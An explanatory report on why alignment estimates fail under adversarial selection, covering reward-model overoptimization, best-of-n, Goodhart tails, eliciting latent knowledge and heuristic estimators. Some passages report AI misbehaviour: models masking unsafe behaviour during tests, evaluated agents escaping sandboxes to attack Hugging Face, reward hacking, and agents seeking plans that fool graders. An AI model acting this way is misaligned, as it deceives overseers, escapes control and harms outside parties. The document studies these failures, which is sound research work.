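# Why Alignment and Elicitation Estimates Fail When an Adversary Chooses the Inputs or the Arguments

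## What is being estimated, and who chooses the cases

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of this work is estimation. Developers want to know how good an answer is, whether a model's claim is true, what a model can do at its best, and how often it will fail once millions of people use it. They can seldom measure these things directly, so they build procedures to estimate them, then train the next model on the estimates or release a model because of them. An estimate can be accurate on typical cases but badly wrong on cases that someone chose because they make it wrong.

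### Average error and largest error

An estimator is a procedure that takes a case, and possibly some arguments about it, and returns a best guess of a quantity. For a case x with true value Y(x), the estimator's guess is f(x) and its error is |f(x) − Y(x)|. An average-case guarantee bounds the average error over cases drawn from one fixed distribution D, which gives the probability of each case. A worst-case guarantee bounds the largest error over a set S of cases, so it holds no matter who picks the case from S.

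The average error and the largest error can be very far apart. Suppose a grader scores answers to an exam question out of 100, and there are a million possible answers, all equally likely. The grader scores 999,999 of them exactly right, and none of those deserves more than 90. The remaining answer is gibberish worth 0, but the grader gives it 100. The average error is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001 points, while the largest error is 100 points. A student who simply answers the question will almost certainly get a fair mark, but one who runs answers past the grader until one gets full marks will hand in the gibberish. The second student is practising adversarial selection, which means choosing inputs or arguments for their effect on an estimate.

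A small largest error guarantees a small average error, since no average exceeds its biggest term. A small average error puts a much weaker limit on the largest one. If D gives a case probability p, an average error of ε limits the error on that case only to ε/p. For the gibberish answer, that limit is 0.0001 divided by 0.000001, or 100 points, which rules out nothing. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) start from the same gap, observing that accuracy is an average over a distribution of inputs and guarantees nothing about any particular input. They contrast accuracy with soundness, a property of some checking algorithms. No model can convince a sound checker of an incorrect output on any input.

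The worst-case version may be unobtainable. In the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's essay *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, one commenter argued that acceptable performance in the worst case is typically impossible in machine learning. Another replied that it depends on the goal, since good predictions in the worst case are out of reach but it is still sensible to want a robot that never deliberately murders its owner. The research nonprofit FAR.AI set a similar standard in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick them into, say, giving away 10% more in a trade. Whether the worst-case version is obtainable therefore depends largely on which errors count and on how wide S is.

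### Alignment methods as estimators

The most widely used estimator in alignment is the reward model, a network trained to stand in for human judgment while another model learns. Given a prompt and a response, it rates the response's quality with a single number. As *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes, developers commonly fit it to pairs of responses that people have compared. If responses a and b receive scores R(a) and R(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Developers then rely on the model's scores for responses that nobody has compared.

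An AI judge does a similar job without the special fitting. Developers prompt a strong language model to score a response or pick the better of two, and use its verdict in place of human judgments. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes this practice alongside reward models. Debate adds arguments to what the judge sees. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game over a question. In Spelda and Stritecky's summary, the user then decides which system gave the more useful answer. Debate is meant to help the judge reach the right verdict on questions that are too hard for it alone.

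Other methods try to get something out of a model that it does not produce by default. This is usually called elicitation, a word with two senses.

One sense concerns what a model knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some actions would lead to footage of a safe diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. A model that predicts this footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it. They propose a readout, called a reporter, that takes the predictor's internal computation and a question ("is the diamond still there?") and returns an answer. People would rely on that answer in exactly the cases where they could not check it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting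 Latent Knowledge*, define a variable as latent if the person asking cannot observe it, and a system as honest if it reports its own belief about that variable. The system need not observe the variable either. For example, an AI and its user may look at the same laser scan of a room, but only the AI may be able to work out the shapes of the objects in it.

The other sense concerns what a model can do. A capability test scores a model on a list of tasks, and developers read the score as evidence about the model's best performance, for instance whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw the ability out. Spelda and Stritecky use the word in this sense when they describe an experiment that used a weaker model's outputs to elicit strong performance from a more capable one. A model can fail in one sense without failing in the other,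 since it might answer factual questions honestly and still perform below its ability on a test.

Finally, some estimators work from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want an estimator that takes the weights and a description of the inputs the model will receive, and produces an estimate of a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Such a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The approach grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposes a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that would estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof.

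### Who does the choosing

The most familiar adversary is an outside attacker, either a person or a person's software. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes adversaries who craft inputs to make a language model give wrong or harmful outputs.

A training process can also act as an adversary without intending to, and this may be the more important case. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. When the score comes from a reward model, training can raise it by finding outputs that the reward model overrates. FAR.AI remarks that the adversary in practice "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains where the overrated outputs come from.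 People have compared only a limited range of responses, and no data constrains the reward model outside that range. Training then favours whatever the reward model overvalues, "amplifying the estimator's errors rather than averaging over them."

The model under evaluation can also choose the cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during tests, so a pass may itself be a sign of deception. In 2023 FAR.AI thought a one-off final check would be hard to fool, since the model would know only part of the test's design and could not practise against it. Agents that can act on the systems around a test have more ways to subvert it. Formenti and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating, which were supposed to stay in isolated environments, exploited weaknesses in the evaluation's infrastructure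 to reach the public internet. Their pursuit of a score meant to measure their capabilities escalated into an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

The remaining adversary is an advocate, who leaves the case unchanged and supplies arguments about it. Examples include a debater and the prover in an interactive proof, a setting from theoretical computer science where a powerful party makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions that party before deciding whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptances for every strategy the prover might use from those that only limit an average error over a distribution of tasks. This is the same distinction between worst case and average case, applied to strategies instead of inputs.

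None of this requires the chooser to want the estimate to be wrong, or to know the true value. The student who keeps trying answers could sincerely believe that the grader is perfect. It is enough that the search keeps whatever gets the highest f(x), because this selects both for high quality and for errors in the answer's favour.

Shlegeris's essay distinguishes situations in which something is optimising against the people in charge from situations in which they are drawing blindly from a space that happens to contain mostly bad things. In a blind draw, if half the possible outcomes are fine, the chance of a fine one is 50%. Under optimisation, the proportions are no longer reassuring. If only one answer in a million fools the grader, a thorough search for high marks will still find it every time. A training process that optimises for reward lacks the malice of Shlegeris's unaligned AI,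 but it still selects for high-scoring answers, so the rarity of bad cases does not make them unlikely to occur.

### Inputs, arguments and models

What someone can choose matters as much as who is choosing. Suppose a company estimates how often a coding assistant writes dangerous code by running it on a thousand test tasks, and a reviewer then reads a summary of the evidence and approves a figure.

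An attacker who wants dangerous code can search for a single request outside the thousand that produces it. This is selection of inputs, in which the attacker changes x while the model and the estimate stay fixed.

An advocate for the release can leave every task unchanged and choose which logs go into the summary. If the chosen logs all favor the same conclusion, the reviewer's estimate will shift even though every log is genuine. In research on heuristic estimators, this is called a cherry-picked argument, meaning one whose steps are all valid but which somebody selected to push the estimate in one direction.

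The company's own training run can change the assistant. If developers keep adjusting it until it passes the thousand tasks, they have selected a model that looks good on those tasks, even if the tasks and the summary are both sound. ARC uses this point to decide what its estimators may learn by sampling. Gradient descent has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but the parameters of nature have not been optimised this way. So ARC is willing to use sampling to measure how often users ask for homework help, but not how often the model misbehaves.

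The tests used to select a model can fail to show which kind of model was selected. The latent-knowledge report illustrates this with two possible reporters, an example that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also starts from. The direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while the human simulator reports what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence. The two give the same answers on every training question where the human labels are right, so training does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. Their answers differ on the questions people cannot check.

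### Why held-out data does not settle the matter

The standard safeguard in machine learning is validation, in which developers keep some data out of training and measure the error on it afterwards. If the held-out cases come from D, and nobody chose them with the estimator f in view, their average error will be close to the average error over D. A case x that someone picks after looking at f does not meet this condition.

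In the exam example, a held-out sample of 1,000 random answers will miss the gibberish 99.9% of the time, and when it does, the measured error will be exactly zero. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that measuring a behaviour with probability p may take on the order of 1/p samples. A larger sample from D would eventually turn up the gibberish, but it would never include a case to which D gives no probability, and an attacker can choose such a case.

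The average error under D still limits the average error on chosen cases if the chooser is weak enough. Suppose the chosen cases follow another distribution Q, and no case is more than C times as likely under Q as under D. Then the average error under Q is at most C times the average error under D. A student who draws 1,000 answers at random and submits the best-scoring one has a C of at most 1,000, so the expected error stays below 0.1 points and validation is still useful. With a million random draws, the chance of drawing the gibberish is about 63%, and the expected error is about 63 points. A search that uses each score to decide where to look next may need far fewer tries. We can't infer from the held-out figure which of these methods a student will use.

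These failures differ from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new data of the same kind. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overfitting from "over-optimization", which means optimizing an external signal, such as a reward model's score, so hard that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. A reward model can pass every held-out test for overfitting and still be vulnerable to over-optimization. Acting on test results can also make a test less reliable. FAR.AI points out that even if developers use a checking tool only to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, those decisions create some optimization pressure against the tool, much as researchers end up overfitting to a test set they never trained on.

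## Choosing inputs that score too high

The exam grader made one enormous mistake, but selection also makes a grader's scores unreliable when its mistakes are small, common and evenly balanced between too high and too low.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a grader's errors average zero, someone who picks the highest-scoring of several answers should expect it to be worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed this for decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and choose the top one. If three options are all truly worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2.04.

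Real options differ in value, so a high score partly reflects true value. An answer's score is f = Y + e, where Y is its true value and e is the grader's error. If Y and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their variances add, so f has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.55.

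To find how much of that is true value, look for a number k that makes Y − kf uncorrelated with f. The covariance of Y with f is Var(Y), because e is independent of Y. The covariance of Y − kf with f is therefore Var(Y) − k(Var(Y) + Var(e)), which is zero when

k = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e)).

Uncorrelated normal variables like these are independent, so Y − kf averages zero whatever the value of f. The expected true value of an answer with score f is therefore kf. Here k, called the shrinkage factor, is 1/2, so the winner's true value and its error each average about 1.77.

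The grader is unbiased, meaning that its scores for answers of a given quality average to that quality. But the picker chooses answers by their scores, and the errors among high-scoring answers do not average to zero.

Picking by score still helped, since the picked answer is worth 1.77 on average, compared with 0 for a random answer and 2.51 for a perfect grader's pick. But its score overstates its value. Halving every score would correct this without changing which answer wins. If the grader is noisier about some answers than others, though, the correction can change the winner. An answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has a shrinkage factor of 1/4 and an expected value of 0.75. This is worse than an answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3, which has a shrinkage factor of 3/4 and an expected value of 1.5.

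A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both make such corrections through hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The corrections are only as accurate as the variances they use. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

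### Directed search

Random sampling inflates the error slowly. In the example above, going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the winner's average error only from 1.77 to 2.72. Someone who knows how the score responds to each part of an input can raise the error far more.

Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, such as the pixels of an image, and the chooser may move each one by ε, which is too little to affect the input's true value. Any change in the score is then a change in the error. Suppose also that the scorer is linear, so moving coordinate i by δᵢ changes the error by wᵢδᵢ, and that the weights wᵢ all have the same size w, but some are positive and some negative.

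If the chooser flips a coin to decide each coordinate's direction, most of the 10,000 contributions cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation εw√10,000, or 100εw. If the chooser instead moves each coordinate in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, every contribution is positive and the sum is 10,000εw. This is 100 times the standard deviation in the random case, even though each coordinate moves by the same amount. In n dimensions the ratio is √n.

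Random changes would take around 10²³ tries to raise the score by even ten standard deviations, a tenth of what an adversary can achieve by knowing the signs of the weights. An adversary who can see the weights can read off all 10,000 signs at once, and one who sees only scores can recover them by changing one coordinate at a time.

Adversarial examples are inputs that fool a classifier although they differ only slightly from ones it gets right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they arise because common neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for many small input changes to add up to a large change in output. They tested this by moving every pixel one fixed step in whichever direction increased the model's loss. The error rate of a simple classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Training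 on random noise helped little. A network trained on images with random changes of the same size per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without them.

Researchers still disagree about whether high dimension is the root cause of adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they exist when a classifier's boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension rises, but left open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The factor of √n does not settle the question, because it only compares chosen changes with random ones, and a chosen change can have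 100 times the effect of a random one without altering the verdict.

### Reward models under selection

Best-of-n sampling applies the 100-answer procedure to language models. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top scorer. Researchers usually measure the strength of this selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over responses of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the probability of a response before selection and P its probability afterwards. For best-of-n the divergence is

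ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the responses' ranks alone. Let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given one. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the best-of-n responses. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 3.6 for the best of 100 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Ties between responses weaken the selection, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) states the formula as an upper limit.

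Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as this divergence grows. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then selected responses by proxy score and checked the gold score. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

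d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality declined more slowly.

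The shrinkage formula cannot produce a peak, because with a positive k a higher score always predicts a higher true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Newer measurements add what the 2022 curves left out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No method of using the data can then gain more than

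σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data cannot say which of the others are better than average. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain grew in line with √(ln M), which is very slow. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%. A developer who allows more divergence than the data can support gets no more true quality for it and risks losing some.

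This decline does not always occur. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using pools of 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses did worse than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in code generation. One reward model's choices were most often correct at n = 2, and their correctness fell by about 6 percentage points by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as n exceeded 1. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so a reward model's large size did not prevent the decline.

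These results are reassuring only for n up to 32. At n = 64, nearly half of winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% of scores would hardly show in any of these tests but could still dominate a search over a million responses. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool is enough to certify that quality keeps rising beyond the pool's size.

The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on which outputs it scores wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) solves a small model exactly to show this. One proxy scores bad outputs too high, but those outputs are rare at first. As optimisation strengthens, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

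### Attempts to fix the scorer

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models so that their separate errors partly cancel. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four graders with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 1/4 and raises the winner's average true value from 1.77 to 2.24. But graders trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of graders leaves an error variance of 0.5, and the winner's average true value cannot pass 2.05. Summarising earlier experiments, Gui and colleagues likewise write that ensembles can mitigate "some overoptimization regimes".

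Adversarial training searches for inputs that fool the model and adds them to its training data with correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes stayed high. That result covers one fast attack on an image classifier. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2022 experiment in which language models were still exploitable after substantial adversarial training.

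Reward modelling has a similar method, in which developers periodically collect fresh human judgments on the current model's outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curves that k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. By this calculation, the extra rounds would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, because that loss is part of α.

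A third approach lowers the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses such a penalty for best-of-n in a setting where true reward depends only on familiar features and the reward model is wrong only on unfamiliar ones. In that setting, the penalty removes error with no downside. Outside it, the penalty will also reject responses that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

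Other work changes how the reward model learns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405. The responses chosen by the standard model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. Those chosen by the paper's Bayesian model had the highest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025), which varies the score gap the model must learn for each pair of responses, reports gold scores that keep rising across the whole range of n it tested. In both cases the gold standard is another reward model, so neither test would reveal an error that the proxy and the gold model share.

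### The shape of the error's tail

The most common safeguard in reinforcement learning penalises divergence from the original model without changing the scorer. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Whether it works even that well depends on how quickly the scorer's errors become rarer as they get larger.

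If a response is equally likely to be good (true value 1) or bad (true value 0) before it is scored, and it then gets a very high score f, the error in that score is f − 1 if the response is good and f if it is bad. The score is evidence that the response is good only to the extent that an error of f − 1 is more likely than an error of f. The table gives the odds that the response is good for error distributions with different tails. Its last column follows the theorem Gui and colleagues prove, which assumes that true values have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them.

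| Error distribution | Odds at a score of 10 | Odds at a score of 100 | True value of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 to 1 | 10⁴³ to 1 | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Levels off above the average |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | Returns to the average |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as in the table's last row. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty fails for heavy-tailed errors. A policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model, yet be no more useful than that model.

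Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, so that scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. If the policy is changed to produce them 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 15 points, and the divergence is only 0.15. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence drops to 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by at most about 0.02.

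Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for light-tailed error. If the error is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without bound. They tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores broadly consistent with light ones. They also searched directly for token sequences that one model overrated, but found only modest gains. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a divergence of over 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

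Yet reward models do get overoptimized. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the independence assumption fails, and they give an example in which it does. True value is normally distributed, and the scorer is exact except on middling responses, where its errors are normal with a variance of 4. The tails are light, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores nearly all come from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting only those scores yields average quality.

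Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can eventually do worse than a random pick. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on a response's true value, then as n grows, the winner's true value tends towards wherever the spread is greatest. Best-of-n therefore ends up choosing bad responses if the scorer is noisiest about them. In one simulated case, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning.

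*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption for heavy tails as well. In its example, large errors occur mostly where true value is low, and stronger selection drives true value to zero, surprisingly faster when the error's tail is thinner. So the tail's shape determines the outcome when errors are independent of quality, but without independence a developer also needs to know which responses have the large errors, and can't learn this from the scores alone. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would benefit from a cap on n, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, while checking whether top-scoring responses were correct worked very well.

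A different penalty can help with the tail itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a much larger penalty for making any response vastly more likely. In the power-law example, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 for the first change of policy and 18.4 for the second, so moving to rarer and more extreme scores now brings a larger penalty. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards. The gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. Their theorem limits how far the proxy score can climb, but it doesn't guarantee true quality, which can still suffer when errors and quality are related.

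### Should an agent maximise a grader's score?

All of these fixes are meant to make a grader or a penalty withstand selection. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this is the wrong aim for advanced agents. He was criticizing designs in which an agent searches for the plan that a grader will rate highest. The grader might be a model of human judgment or a formula that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a capable one will find them. Turner expects that nobody will build a grader that withstands this search, and concludes that the design is doomed.

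Turner illustrates the point with two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first. As they grow cleverer, the second child learns what besides hard work raises his mother's ratings, and eventually finds an argument or a string of nonsense that earns a perfect rating. The first child has no motive to look for such things. Turner thinks a simple goal doesn't help, because a powerful enough search would also exploit a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers. Bayesian shrinkage doesn't help either, since a wide search will also find errors in the prior and the variance estimates.

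Turner argues that an agent can still defeat a grader that improves along with it. Judging a plan is easier than devising one, but Turner says this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. Go offers some evidence. FAR.AI reports that it trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and that the adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. Go programs learn by playing against opponents who are trying to beat them, so one might have expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

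Another reply is to search less hard. A quantilizer picks at random from the top 1%, for example, of plans drawn from some trusted source. This limits the expected error to 100 times the source's average, just as drawing only 1,000 answers limited the exam student's error. Turner objects that somebody must supply a source whose top 1% is mostly good plans, and it is unclear where to get one for tasks beyond human ability. Turner agrees that the curse is mild for modest searches. A person choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one, but is unlikely to come to serious harm.

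FAR.AI is also pessimistic about graders, and in 2023 estimated a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI. But it sees the problem as a matter of degree, and favours "fault tolerant" methods that keep working when the models that help with alignment are exploitable. One example is imitation learning, where training a model to copy demonstrations gives it little incentive to fool a grader, but also limits it to around human performance.

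Turner's argument is about what a trained agent wants, and Turner explicitly allows using a grader during training to instil better motives. But training itself favours whatever the grader overrates, whether or not the agent ever thinks about the grader. An agent that simply cares about diamonds would have no reason to deceive a diamond-counter, but its developers would still need a training signal that rewards caring about diamonds more than it rewards looking good to the counter.

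## Misleading an estimator with true but hand-picked arguments

An estimator that takes arguments can go wrong even on a fixed input, because someone else chooses which true facts about the input to supply, whereas misleading a reward model requires finding an input that it scores too highly. Mathematics is the clearest setting for studying this problem, since the quantity being estimated has one fixed value and anyone can check each fact.

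### Best guesses without proof

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they cannot prove. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent events, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows, which supports the conjecture.

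Christiano and colleagues, who discussed this example in 2022, call the key step the presumption of independence. Someone who has estimates for the averages of X and Y, but doesn't know how X and Y are related, should estimate the average of XY by multiplying the two estimates. This default estimate should change once somebody points out a connection. With twin primes, any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together with similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 30%.

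The default can also fail completely. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Someone who had not noticed this would have given a false conclusion a probability of 1, because the calculation allows for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed. No one has found such a flaw in the twin prime estimate or proved the conjecture. In September 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) reported that the statistician and OpenAI researcher Weijie Su had used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The record was 246 from 2014 until the end of August 2026, when the first of several improvements appeared. Su thought a proof for a gap of 2 was still a long way off.

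The same reasoning works outside number theory. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and we can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

A heuristic estimator would turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. It would take a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and return a best guess G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). An argument might be a calculation of one part of Y, or a proof that two parts always rise and fall together. The estimator would not look for arguments itself, so its guess could only be as good as the arguments it was given. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022) places the idea between interpretability, which means understanding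 what happens inside a network, and formal verification. A machine could check a heuristic argument even if no person understood it, and the argument might be much easier to find than a proof because it would not have to establish anything with certainty.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want such an estimator to have six properties:

- **Constants:** the estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
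- **Respect for proofs:** for any proof that Y is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- **Irrelevant arguments** leave the estimate unchanged.
- **Repeating or reordering** the arguments leaves it unchanged.
- **Presumption of independence:** if the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

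These conditions rule out some natural designs, such as an estimator that always returns the midpoint of the range its arguments prove. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nothing more can be proved about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for AB, though AB would average 1/4 if A and B were independent fair coin flips. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0, so the products add up to 1 and the estimator violates linearity.

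In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, lacks respect for proofs. It keeps track of the correlations listed in its arguments and treats all others as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the arguments include the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, both correctly given as 0.9, but omit the covariance of X and Z. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. The two given covariances imply that the omitted one is at least 0.6.

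### Why a proof needs no trusted source

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. A sound verifier never accepts a proof of a false statement, no matter who wrote it or why. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof arrived as roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the proof-checking language Lean and its library, endorsed it the next day. They did not need to check whether Alpöge or Claude had left out inconvenient facts, because no further fact can make a valid proof invalid.

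A heuristic estimate depends on what the arguments leave out, because the estimator fills every gap with a default. Even true arguments can make the estimate worse, as Christiano and colleagues show with a small example. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no evidence favoring either value, so that the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. The researchers therefore left monotonic improvement, the property that a further argument never increases the error, off their list of desired properties.

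A randomly chosen argument still helps on average. Over the eight possible combinations of signs, the average error is 1.5 before anyone reveals a term, and revealing one at random cuts it to 1. But someone who always reveals the most misleading term raises the average error to 2, even though every value they reveal is true.

### Twenty digits

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues illustrated heuristic estimation with a sum that anyone can check. Take the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, and let Y be the sum of these twenty digits. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and so averages 4.5, which makes the default estimate 90. Since √101 is 10.049875…, the first digit is 5, and a proof of this changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The full list is

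5 4 1 9 0 0 0 4 6 8 3 5 5 8 5 9 3 0 2 1

and the true sum is 78. If someone reveals the digits in this order, the estimate wanders between 77 and 91 before it ends at 78.

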